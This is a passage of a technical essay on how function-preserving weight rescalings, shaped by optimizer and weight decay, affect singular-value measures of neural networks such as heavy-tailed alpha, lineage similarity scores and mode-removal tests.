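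In the earlier example with target 6, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 6)². If both weights start at 0.1, their squares stay equal, and both end at √6, or about 2.45. If they start at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, the difference of their squares stays at 9. The final weights must then satisfy w₁w₂ = 6 and w₁² − w₂² = 9, which gives w₁ = √12 ≈ 3.46 and w₂ = √3 ≈ 1.73.

Weights are balanced when each unit's incoming and outgoing norms are equal. Training from small weights ends close to balance because the norms grow large relative to their initial differences. Du and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with three weight matrices, whose squared Frobenius norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 in one run. After 10,000 steps they were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The ratio of the first to the last fell from about 100 to 1.2, while the difference between the first two only rose from about 9 to 9.85.

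Du and colleagues count Kaiming initialization, a common scheme for ReLU networks, among those that start with small differences. It draws each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the matrix. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs, each hidden unit starts with a squared incoming norm of about 2 and a squared outgoing norm of about 0.5. That difference of 1.5 is small only if the weights grow a lot during training.

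*Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Ganev and colleagues, 2022) uses the conserved quantities as coordinates on the set of equivalent minima. It finds that gradient flow from common initializations reaches only a small part of that set. Trained networks are therefore far from random members of their sets, as the reply claims, but the initialization determines which part they reach.

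### What weight decay adds

Weight decay reduces this dependence on the starting point. Its L2 form adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights with norm 4 and outgoing weights with norm 1, so that it contributes 16 + 1 = 17 to the sum. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both norms 2, which reduces the contribution to 4 + 4 = 8 without changing the function.

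Rescaling by c changes norms p and q to cp and q/c. The sum c²p² + q²/c² is smallest when the two terms are equal, and both norms are then √(pq). *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) gives the same condition with the bias counted in the incoming norm. Every ReLU unit with non-zero incoming and outgoing weights has exactly one such scaling, so only one member of each set of hidden-unit rescalings minimizes the penalty.

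Weight decay removes the imbalance gradually. With decay strength λ, gradient flow multiplies the difference of squared norms by e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the difference takes about 35,000 steps to halve. Kunin and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet in batches of 256, which is about 39,000 steps. Decay of this strength would therefore remove only about half of the initial difference. At the same learning rate and λ = 0.005, the difference halves in about 700 steps.

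### Singular values of neighbouring matrices

Du and colleagues prove that when no activation function separates two weight matrices, gradient flow keeps the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ constant. Each diagonal entry is the difference between the squared norms of one unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and the other entries involve dot products between the weights of different units. If the matrix starts at zero, W₁W₁ᵀ equals W₂ᵀW₂ throughout training, so W₁ and W₂ have the same non-zero singular values.

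The value and output matrices of an attention head form such a pair if they have no biases, because the loss depends on them only through their product. If that product ends up as diag(3, 1), gradient flow from tiny weights gives both matrices singular values close to √3 and 1, as in the balanced factorization. Weight decay also balances the two matrices. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves, for a class of models whose loss depends only on a product of this general kind, that balanced weights are exactly those with the smallest norm.

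The reply is strongest in this case. The earlier argument was that we can choose an invertible matrix M to give W_V any positive singular values. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, point out that a rotation leaves the L2 penalty unchanged, but a general M does not. If weight decay has had time to minimize the penalty, only rotations keep it at its minimum, and they don't change singular values. The singular values of W_V are then the square roots of those of the product W_O W_V, and head rescaling cannot change that product.

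*Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) extends the matrix law to some ReLU units. For networks with one output and no biases, the paper shows that the law holds for units that are active on every training example, as long as no weight changes sign. It also proves that the law fails for ReLU layers in general. When two units are active on different inputs, gradient flow still conserves the difference of squared norms for each unit, but the matrix entries that involve both units can change.

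Balance therefore does not make the spectra of neighbouring ReLU layers match. In the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), W₁ is the identity matrix and W₂ is (1, 1). Each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights both have norm 1, so the network is balanced. But W₁ has two singular values of 1, while W₂ has only one, equal to √2. Without the ReLUs, weight decay could lower the sum of squared weights from 4 to about 2.83 by moving to two matrices with the same product, each with one non-zero singular value of about 1.19.

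### Finite steps

Real optimizers take finite steps. If η is the learning rate and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two weights, one step of gradient descent changes the difference of squares to

w₁² − w₂² − 2η(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂) + η²(g₁² − g₂²).

The rescaling symmetry makes the term with 2η zero, so each step adds η²(g₁² − g₂²). *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) describes the same error, of order η², for linear networks.

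In the example with target 6, the error reduces the imbalance. At w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, the gradients are 0 and −36. A step with η = 0.01 gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.36, and the difference of squares falls from 9 to 8.87. According to *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), finite steps in such two-weight models systematically lead toward flatter minima, where the weights are more equal.

Noisy gradients can change the outcome. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the error averages to zero only when the two squared gradients are equal on average. *Learning the identity* (2026) derives this condition, which differs from equal norms, for layers whose product is the identity matrix.

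For example, take a ReLU unit with 100 independent inputs of variance 1 and one output, and suppose the network's remaining errors are pure noise. When the unit is active, the gradient of its incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weight times the input vector, whose length is about 10. The gradient of its outgoing weight is proportional to its activation, which is typically about as large as the norm of the incoming weights. The squared gradients are equal on average when the incoming norm is about ten times the outgoing one. Finite steps push the ratio of incoming to outgoing norm toward 10, while weight decay pushes it toward 1.

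Kunin and colleagues combine all these effects in one equation. If D is the squared incoming norm minus the squared outgoing norm, then

D(t) = e^(−2λt) · D(0) + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) (‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²) dτ.

The first term is what remains of the initialization, and the second adds up the errors from finite steps, with recent ones weighted most. If the gradient norms stay constant, D settles at η(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²)/(2λ). For the same gradients, doubling the learning rate doubles the final imbalance, and doubling the weight decay halves it.

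Kunin and colleagues checked the equation on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on Tiny ImageNet without batch normalization. They tracked the difference between squared channel norms in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers at several strengths of weight decay. The equation matched the measurements almost perfectly. However, evaluating it requires gradients recorded during the run, so it cannot predict the imbalance in advance. With strong enough decay, the difference shrank exponentially to zero. With weaker decay, it followed complicated paths, and they saw no other pattern.

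More recent tests suggest that the conserved quantities stay fairly close to their initial values when the steps are small. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) tracked these quantities in ten training runs for each setup, including attention with rotary position encoding. The deviation stayed bounded and was larger at higher learning rates.

### Adam and Muon

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. In an idealized version, all weights move at the same speed, each in the direction set by the sign of its gradient. In the example with target 6, w₁ and w₂ then grow by equal amounts, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant instead of w₁² − w₂². From w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, training ends where w₁ − w₂ = 3 and w₁w₂ = 6.

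| Training of w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) | Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (0.1, 0.1) | (2.45, 2.45) |
| Gradient flow | (3, 0) | (3.46, 1.73) |
| Idealized Adam | (3, 0) | (4.37, 1.37) |
| Gradient flow with very weak weight decay, run for a long time | (3, 0) | About (2.45, 2.45) |

The first three networks compute exactly the same function, 6 · ReLU(x), and the last comes very close to it. The task is the same in every row, yet the first layer's singular value ranges from 2.45 to 4.37.

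Adam may have no such conservation law in larger networks. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) confirms that idealized Adam conserves |w₁| − |w₂| for a product of two numbers, but found no conserved quantity in numerical tests of larger two-layer linear networks and attention layers.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that an optimizer with a separate step size for each weight is guaranteed to preserve balance only if all the step sizes are equal. It also compares how optimizers factor a matrix into two smaller ones, starting from weights of about 0.001. Muon and Shampoo, which transform the gradient of a whole matrix at once, produced far less balanced factors than gradient descent. Muon still recovered the target matrix almost exactly, so a good result is not evidence that the factors are balanced.

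### Scales that a norm cancels

In the pre-norm transformers described earlier, multiplying all the weights that write to the residual stream by c leaves the function unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant ε. The gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is therefore perpendicular to the weights themselves, taken together as one vector θ. A step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer, so gradient steps enlarge θ while weight decay shrinks it. For SGD with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the two effects cancel when η‖g‖² = 2λ‖θ‖², where g is the gradient. Doubling θ halves g, so the final size of θ is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4). If the other factors stay the same, training with 16 times the weight decay halves every singular value of the writing matrices.

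The optimizer also affects this scale. Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but equal non-zero singular values, so its steps do not get smaller as the weights grow. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026) calculates that without weight decay, the norm of a matrix grows as t^(1/2) under Muon and as t^(1/4) under SGD, where t is here the number of steps. Late in training, 16 times as many steps would multiply the norm by 4 under Muon but only by 2 under SGD. The paper is preliminary and assumes that the loss does not depend on the scale of the matrix. This is true when a normalization layer directly follows the matrix, but in a model like GPT-2 it is true only if the embeddings and all the matrices that write to the residual stream are rescaled together.

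Normalization gains cause a different problem when training applies weight decay to the matrices but not to the gains, as it often does. Suppose a column of a reading matrix has norm 2 and its gain is 1. Shrinking the column to norm 1 and raising the gain to 2 preserves the function and lowers the column's contribution to the weight decay penalty from 4 to 1. With norm 0.1 and a gain of 20, the contribution is 0.01. The penalty has no minimum here, because shrinking the column and raising the gain to match always lowers it further.

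Under gradient flow, the square of each gain minus the squared norm of its column grows at a rate of 2λ times that squared norm. If several matrices share the gain, the squared norms of their columns are added together. The stored singular values of a reading matrix therefore depend partly on how long training lasted, although folding the gains into the matrix removes this effect.

It is unclear how far this drift goes in practice. Liu and colleagues plotted very large gains for Gemma 3, which would fit the drift, but small gains for their other models, which would not. Adam's steps and the limited length of training could both account for the difference.

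### Comparisons within and between training recipes

There are few direct measurements of balance in large trained models. Kim's are the most reassuring, because the differences in norm between paired attention matrices are mild, which makes an extreme rescaling between them unlikely. But even if the norms were equal, the heads might not have reached the balanced factorization.

So the final scale depends on the training recipe as well as the task. Comparing spectra is safest between networks with the same architecture, initialization, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and number of steps, such as networks that differ only in their training data. Even two checkpoints from one run can differ in scale, because weight decay has had longer to remove the initial imbalance in the later one. Between models from different developers, a gap in singular values may come from the optimizer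 or from undecayed gains, and one would have to rule out both before attributing the gap to what the models compute.

Perfect balance would make singular values more informative. In a balanced ReLU unit, the incoming and outgoing weight norms both equal the square root of their product, which rescaling cannot change, so a large norm indicates a strong path through the unit. But a strong path has little effect on the output if its inputs are small. For example, the network with outputs 3 · ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) is balanced when both weight matrices are diag(√3, 1), and the top mode of W₁ then responds to x₁. If x₁ is typically a tenth the size of x₂, removing that mode changes the output less than removing the other mode.

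## Testing whether a spectral measure survives rescaling

The training recipe narrows the range of likely scales but does not fix them, so a claim about a spectrum needs a test that works whatever the recipe was. One can rescale the network at random, without changing its function, and see whether the claim still holds:

1. List the rescalings that the architecture allows.
2. Draw random factors and apply them.
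3. Confirm that the outputs agree with the original ones up to rounding error.
4. Recompute the measure from the new weights.
5. Reject any conclusion that changes.

### Running the test

The table lists the rescalings for four kinds of network. A Llama-type model here has an RMSNorm before each layer, rotary position encoding and a SwiGLU MLP. The last column describes the same model with norms only on the layer outputs, as in OLMo 2. The table omits permutations of hidden units and rotations of the residual stream because they don't change singular values.

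| Rescaling | ReLU network | GPT-2 | Llama-type model | Norms only on layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | A positive factor for each unit | None that is exact | A factor for each unit, between W_up and W_down | As in the Llama-type model |
| Gains and reading matrices | None | A factor for each channel, and a constant along each row after folding | A factor for each channel | None |
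| Whole residual stream | None | One factor for everything that writes to the stream | One factor for everything that writes to the stream | One factor for the embeddings and output gains, and its inverse for the reading matrices |
| Queries and keys | None | Any invertible M for each head | A rotation and a positive factor for each pair of entries | The same, or less if the model normalizes queries and keys |
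| Values and outputs | None | Any invertible M for each head | Any invertible M for each head or group | As in the Llama-type model |
| One matrix alone | None | None | None | A positive factor for the value matrix, W_O, W_up or W_down |

A conclusion has to survive every rescaling in its column, including combinations of them.

The range of the random factors matters most for conclusions about order. In the earlier ReLU layer with W₁ = diag(3, 1), the two modes swap places only if the second unit's factor is more than three times the first's. With factors between 1/2 and 2, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 2 percent of draws produce a swap, and a set of 20 draws contains none about two times in three. With factors between 1/16 and 16, about 32 percent of draws produce a swap, and a set of 20 almost always contains at least one. For an attention head, one can build M from a rotation,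 a moderate stretch along each axis and a second rotation, which keeps the rounding error small when inverting M.

The output check catches mistakes in the rescaling. It should compare the outputs and not just the accuracy, which can stay the same while the outputs change. It also helps to break the rescaling on purpose, for instance by not dividing the outgoing weights, and confirm that the outputs then differ. Many language models come in 16-bit formats with rounding errors large enough to hide a mistake, so one should convert the weights to a more precise format before the check.

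The fourth step is to rerun the code behind the original claim, because an estimate can depend on scale even when the quantity it estimates does not. The local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's complexity, is an example. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define it by how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a trained network shrinks as the allowed extra loss decreases. They prove that smooth, invertible changes of the weights leave it the same. But their practical estimator samples weights near the trained ones and penalizes their squared distance from the trained weights. Rescaling changes those distances, so it may change the estimate.

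The last step is to check whether the conclusion changes, because the measure can change without affecting it. If α moves from 3.1 to 3.3, for example, a conclusion that only requires α to be between 2 and 6 still holds. Some conclusions fail only for extreme rescaling factors, such as when one hidden unit has a thousand times the scale of another. One can defend such a conclusion by arguing that training never produces differences that large, but it then depends on that argument as well as on the spectrum.

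### Which measures change

For the common measures, a little algebra gives the result in advance.

| Measure | One factor for the whole matrix | A factor for each unit or channel |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm (the largest singular value) | Changes | Can change |
| Frobenius norm | Changes | Can change |
| α times the logarithm of the largest squared singular value | Changes | Can change |
| Ratio of two singular values | Same | Can change |
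| Stable rank | Same | Can change |
| Tail exponent α | Same | Can change |
| Rank | Same | Same |

For example, suppose two hidden ReLU units have the identity matrix as their incoming weights. Its singular values are both 1, so its stable rank is 2. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 makes both singular values 10 and leaves the stable rank at 2. Multiplying only the first unit's weights by 10 gives diag(10, 1), which has a stable rank of (100 + 1)/100 = 1.01. By this measure, the layer goes from two equally strong modes to practically one, although the network computes the same function if the first unit's outgoing weights are divided by 10.

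Inserting an invertible M inside an attention head has the same effects as those in the last column. All these multiplications preserve rank, though the constants that LayerNorm allows along each row can change it by one. But rank is rarely informative, because most trained matrices of the same shape have the same rank. Random starting weights give nearly every matrix full rank, and training seldom reduces it.

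### The case for α

Researchers have made the strongest claims for α. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization starts from the spectrum of an untrained matrix. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers, its squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. Training introduces correlations between the entries, and some squared singular values move far past that edge. In many trained networks, the upper part of the distribution looks like a power law, in which the density of squared singular values at λ falls as λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail.

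Martin and Mahoney interpret the heavy tail as a sign that training itself regularizes the network, meaning that it favours solutions that work on new data. They report that most layers of well-trained models have an α between 2 and 6. On this account, a value below 2 indicates overfitting and a value above 6 indicates that the layer has learned too little. The boundaries vary between papers, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 as the good range.

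*SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, adds that models with smaller α tend to be better when α is between 2 and 6. It treats 2 as a critical value because the variance of the distribution is infinite below it. But for a density that falls as λ^(−α), the variance is already infinite below 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. *SETOL* also assumes that the parts of a matrix that help a network generalize lie in the tail, among the largest singular values, which is a form of the idea that large singular values mark the important modes.

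*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) provides the main evidence. It analysed hundreds of published pretrained models to see whether the weights alone could indicate quality. Such a measure would be very useful because people who download a model often have neither its training data nor its test data. Other researchers have since used α to decide how much to prune from each layer of a language model, set each layer's learning rate and weight decay, choose when to stop training, and predict whether a model leaks private training data.

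One strength of α is that per-layer rescaling can't change it, so an overall difference in scale between two matrices doesn't distort a comparison of their α values. Per-unit rescaling is another matter. A common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, apply to the upper half of the spectrum. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the squared singular values and k is half their number, the estimate is

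α = 1 + k / (ln(λ₁/λₖ₊₁) + … + ln(λₖ/λₖ₊₁)).

A ReLU layer with incoming weights diag(1, 2, 4, 8) has squared singular values 64, 16, 4 and 1, so α = 1 + 2/(ln 16 + ln 4), or about 1.48. Multiplying the third unit's incoming weights by 0.55 and the fourth's by 0.3, and dividing their outgoing weights by the same factors, changes the matrix to diag(1, 2, 2.2, 2.4) and raises α to about 4.60. Four values are far too few for a serious fit, but the example shows how rescaling can move a layer from "overfitted" to "well trained" without changing the function.

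Rescaling can also give the singular values of a large untrained matrix a heavy-tailed distribution. The rows of a wide random matrix are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. If a few rows are multiplied by much larger factors than the rest, each produces a singular value close to its new length. Drawing the squares of the factors from a power law with exponent 3 therefore gives the squared singular values a tail with an exponent of about 3. In a ReLU network, rescaling the outgoing weights can cancel all these factors and leave the network's function unchanged, so a heavy tail alone does not prove that the layer has learned anything.

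Small differences in scale are probably harmless, but the earlier bound on singular values does not guarantee it. For an α of 4, the logarithms in the Hill formula average 1/3. If the largest factor is only 1.1 times the smallest, each logarithm can change by up to 0.19 under the bound, so α could end up anywhere from 2.9 to 8.0. Random factors would usually move α much less than this, because they do not systematically stretch one end of the spectrum. The test is still needed to measure how much α moves in a particular network.

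### Resetting layers instead of rescaling them

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) make the broadest criticism of α in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. Following Dinh and colleagues' argument about flat minima, they prove that per-layer rescaling of a ReLU network with two weight matrices can push several measures above or below any positive value. These include the spectral norm, the Frobenius norm and versions of α that also depend on the size of the singular values. The theorem doesn't cover α itself, and they point out that it doesn't cover stable rank either.

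For α, they therefore relied on experiments with another kind of change. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) had replaced a single layer's trained weights with either their values before training or new random values. They called a layer "robust" if the network still worked afterwards and "critical" if it did not. Mason-Williams and colleagues treated replacing a robust layer as a function-preserving change and tested whether α stayed the same.

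They trained 100 ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 512 units to recognize handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8 percent accuracy, and each of the six weight matrices had an average α between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the good range. The researchers then reset one matrix at a time to its initial values.

| Matrix reset to initial values | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Predictions that stayed the same | Increase in loss |
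|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39.9 | 57% | 1.23 |
| Second | 6.3 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Third | 1.9 | 96% | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 97% | 0.32 |
| Fifth | 1.7 | 96% | 0.36 |
| Sixth | 7.0 | 91% | 0.52 |

New random values did far more damage, lowering accuracy by about 87 points in every layer, to chance level. Yet α was similar in both cases, widely scattered and mostly above 6. It did not distinguish the first matrix, which the network needs, from the middle ones, or harmless resets from severely damaging ones.

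Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random values in larger models. The rank correlation between a randomized layer's α and the model's performance was −0.038 in GPT-2 and −0.134 in GPT-2 Large. It was also close to zero in two image classifiers. In GPT-2 Large, randomizing one layer's combined query, key and value matrix lowered next-token prediction accuracy from 43.9 to 43.6 percent on average, and the randomized matrices had an average α of 22.9.

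These resets are a different test from exact rescaling because they changed the networks' outputs. Even for the second to fifth matrices, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 6.3 points and the loss rose by about 0.3. In the language model Pythia-1B, average accuracy fell from 47.7 percent to between 33.3 and 42.7 percent, depending on the type of matrix, although the paper describes accuracy as "typically preserved". Which layers tolerate a reset also depends on the training method, as Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) found for image classifiers with the same architecture and training data.

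A more basic difficulty is that a reset matrix is untrained, and the theory predicts a high α for untrained matrices. A jump in α from 4 to 20 after a reset therefore correctly indicates that the layer has lost its training. The near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they compare randomized layers with one another, and α varies a great deal between random matrices by chance. Mason-Williams and colleagues found values from 3.5 to 56.6 among 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 matrices, and nobody would expect that variation to predict accuracy.

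About 17 percent of those untrained matrices had an α between 2 and 6, so an α in that range in one layer is poor evidence of training. Finding it in every layer is much better evidence, because four untrained matrices of this size would all fall in the range only about once in 1,300 cases, if the chances are independent.

The resets do show that α is a poor guide to importance. Many matrices in GPT-2 Large can lose their trained values with little effect on the output, even when their α indicates that they are well trained.

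### Training with a fixed spectrum

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether a network needs a particular α to learn. They wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, chose singular values that gave the α they wanted, and trained only the directions in U and V. They trained ten networks with α fixed in each of three ranges, 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20, and reported no meaningful difference in accuracy. This is more direct evidence than the resets because every layer took part in training.

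However, the networks were not very accurate. Those with an α of 18 to 20 classified 90.2 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 96.8 percent for ordinary training and typically about 92 percent for a simple linear classifier. The experiment shows that networks with very different spectra can reach the same modest accuracy, but α might still matter for the last few percentage points.

A second experiment, with ten runs for each setup, allowed different parts of the decomposition to change. All singular values started at 1.

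| What training could change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% |
| Output directions only | 93.2% |
| Input directions only | 94.9% |
| Both sets of directions | 95.5% |
| Input directions and singular values | 97.4% |
| Everything | 97.5% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from changing the directions, but letting the singular values change along with both sets of directions cut the error rate from 4.5 to 2.5 percent. The most accurate network had an average α of about 34, far outside the good range.

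The good range may partly reflect the initializations that most developers use, which would explain part of the pattern in published models. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the spectrum of the initial weights, networks that started with a higher α tended to finish with a higher one, and those with standard initializations finished between 2 and 6. Networks that started with an α between 1 and 3 failed to learn. However, training also pulled high values down toward the good range.

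### Other evidence and the defenders' position

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, gives a counterexample that involves no resets. Verma trained GPT-2-style models with LayerNorm and with a tanh function that limits activations in its place. In the largest pair, with 3.78 billion parameters and trained on 118 million tokens, the average α was 4.04 for the tanh model and 5.44 for the LayerNorm model. If lower values in this range indicate quality, the tanh model should have been better, but its validation loss was 27.9 percent higher. The difference in loss was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and both models were trained on far less text than is normal for their size. Still, the tanh version had the lower α in nine of the ten combinations of model size and data that Verma checked, and it had the higher loss at every model size when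 trained on 118 million tokens.

Defenders of α do not seem to have published a reply to Mason-Williams and colleagues, although an earlier workshop paper, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, made the same criticism. Work that supports α continues, including *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). Some users of α accept part of the criticism. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which uses α to follow a network through training, warns that a value in the good range does not guarantee good performance. It also says that some very well-trained models have layers with a much larger α, and leaves the explanation to theory that is "not yet fully understood."

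The survey of hundreds of models is compatible with the counterexamples. α may well correlate with quality among published models trained in similar ways, but that does not make α a property of the function a network computes or justify inferring from a heavy tail that modes are important.

### A similarity score built from α

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues use α for a different purpose, to find out whether one language model descends from another. They estimate α for seven matrices in every layer: query, key, value, attention output, gate, up and down. For each matrix type, they compute the rank correlation between the two models' α values across layers, then average the seven correlations. A score of 1 means that, for every matrix type, ranking the layers by α gives the same order in both models.

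The score is designed to withstand changes to the weights that leave the model's outputs the same. It was tested on three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama-2, Qwen-1.5 and Mistral). One test multiplied each query matrix by a random number and divided the matching key matrix by it, then did the same to the value and output matrices. Another shuffled the hidden units of the MLP layers. The score stayed at 1 in both tests. The score from a rival method, which compares the weights entry by entry, dropped as the scaling grew stronger and fell to zero after the shuffling.

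This is a weak test because the score could not have failed it. When a whole matrix is multiplied by a single factor, the factor cancels in the Hill formula, and permuting hidden units does not change the singular values. The paper's proof covers only these cases and other orthogonal transformations.

Llama-2 allows many more rescalings, and together they can change α for all seven types of matrix in the score. A strong test would apply all these rescalings and vary their strength across layers, because raising every layer's α by the same amount would leave the rank correlations at 1.

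The score may still work well on models that nobody has deliberately rescaled. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues used it to match 126 of 128 models to the correct base model out of eight. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.97 against the original. But the first Llama-7B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92, while a copy of Llama-2-7B with 30 percent of its weights removed scored only 0.89. A similar architecture and training recipe can apparently produce a similar pattern of α without shared weights.

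The same caution applies to their predictions of benchmark results. They estimated each model's results from the three models with the most similar α patterns, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the estimates were off by about 2 points on average. With 499 models in the collection, many of those three closest matches may come from the same family as the model being predicted, which could explain the accuracy. Family resemblance is probably not the whole explanation, however, because within two Llama families the predicted order of the fine-tuned models correlated significantly with the true order in seven of eight comparisons.

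Deliberate disguise is a harder problem. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues suggest using the score to protect intellectual property, but someone who copied a model would have a reason to hide its origin. They could apply a different M to every head and different factors to every hidden unit without changing the model's answers.

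## Testing importance by removing modes

Random rescaling can show that a conclusion about a spectrum is unreliable, but it doesn't measure how much any mode contributes. Removing the mode measures this directly. One computes the SVD of a weight matrix, sets the chosen singular value to zero, multiplies the factors back together, and measures how much the network's loss rises on the same data. This increase is the mode's importance.

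Removing a single mode out of thousands rarely has a measurable effect, as Millidge and Black found in GPT-2, so most tests remove modes in groups. If size predicts importance, removing the largest tenth of the modes should raise the loss most, and removing each successive tenth should raise it less than the one before.

The result also depends on what replaces the mode. Setting a singular value to zero removes both the mode's average contribution, which a bias could supply, and the part that varies between inputs. Suppose a mode has a singular value of 1 and its input has a mean of 0.8 and a mean square of 1. Zeroing the mode gives a mean squared error of 1, while replacing its contribution with the average gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The removal studies described below all replace the mode with zero.

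### One function, two results

The earlier ReLU network has W₁ = diag(3, 1), W₂ = I and no biases. Suppose its two inputs are independent, always positive, and each have a mean square of 1. The ReLU then changes nothing, and the outputs are 3x₁ and x₂. Keeping only the top mode of W₁ sets the second output to 0, so the mean squared error is the mean of x₂², which is 1.

In the equivalent network with W₁ = diag(1, 3) and W₂ = diag(3, 1/3), the top mode of W₁ acts on x₂. Keeping only that mode sets the first output to 0, so the error is the mean of (3x₁)², or 9. Applying the same procedure to two networks that compute the same function therefore produces two different functions, (3x₁, 0) and (0, x₂).

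| Network | Singular value of the mode that reads x₁ | Error if removed | Singular value of the mode that reads x₂ | Error if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ = diag(3, 1), W₂ = I | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| W₁ = diag(1, 3), W₂ = diag(3, 1/3) | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Removing a given mode degrades both networks equally. The results differ because the rule "keep the largest" selects a different mode in each.

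Rescaling usually changes the modes themselves, so a given mode of the original network has no counterpart in the rescaled one. The choice of scaling factors can therefore determine which hidden unit is preserved when modes are removed. In the earlier example with W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], enlarging the first row before keeping only the top mode preserved the first hidden unit and distorted the second. Enlarging the second row by a very large factor instead keeps the second row at (1, 2) and changes the first to (0.8, 1.6), once the rescaling is undone.

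Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant c or rotating the residual stream keeps the modes in the same order, so removing the ten smallest before or after the change gives equivalent networks. The result of removing every singular value below a fixed cutoff, such as 0.1, does depend on c.

Mild per-unit rescaling can only slightly increase the error from truncation. Let Wₖ be the matrix that keeps only the k largest modes of W. By the Eckart–Young theorem, truncating DW to k modes gives a matrix at least as close to DW as DWₖ is. The distance from DW to DWₖ is at most max(D) times the distance from W to Wₖ, and undoing the rescaling multiplies the error by at most 1/min(D). Rescaling before truncation can therefore increase the error in the weights by a factor of at most max(D)/min(D). In the diagonal example, this limit is 9 and the error grew by a factor of 3. If the largest scaling factor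 is 1.1 times the smallest, the error grows by at most 10 percent.

### Removing the smaller modes

Sharma, Ash and Misra, in *The Truth Is in There* (2023), removed the smaller modes of selected matrices in trained transformers, a method they call LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). They first tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts such as a person's mother tongue. They changed one matrix at a time and removed between 10 and 99.75 percent of its modes.

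Many matrices could lose well over 90 percent of their modes before performance dropped. In the attention layers, removing modes seldom changed performance much. In the MLPs, removing modes raised the loss on CounterFact in early layers and lowered it from about layer 20 onward. The best single change kept 1 percent of the modes (about 40 of 4,096) in the last layer's MLP input matrix and raised accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 percent. Combining changes to several layers raised it to 29.2 percent.

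Sharma and colleagues then tried eight tasks on each of three models: GPT-J, Llama-2 7B and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. For each combination, they used a fifth of the data to search for the best matrix and the best number of modes, and measured the result on the rest. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations, stayed the same in one, and fell by 0.1 points in one. The table shows five of the combinations.

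| Model and task | Modes kept in the chosen matrix | Accuracy before and after | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 1% | 13.1%, 24.0% | 5.78, 5.05 |
| GPT-J, gender from a biography | 1% | 70.9%, 97.5% | 3.86, 4.20 |
| GPT-J, HotPotQA (open questions with long answers) | 10% | 19.6%, 19.5% | 3.40, 3.39 |
| Llama-2, reasoning about beliefs | 1% | 44.8%, 63.4% | 0.78, 0.73 |
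| RoBERTa, profession from a biography | 90% | 64.5%, 72.5% | 4.91, 6.44 |

In six of the 24 combinations, accuracy rose but the loss got worse. The changes that helped GPT-J on CounterFact also made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 4.8 to 5.0 for MLP input matrices and to 4.9 for output matrices, corresponding to loss increases of about 0.04 and 0.02. The same modes can help with one task and hurt another, so a claim about importance needs to include the measure.

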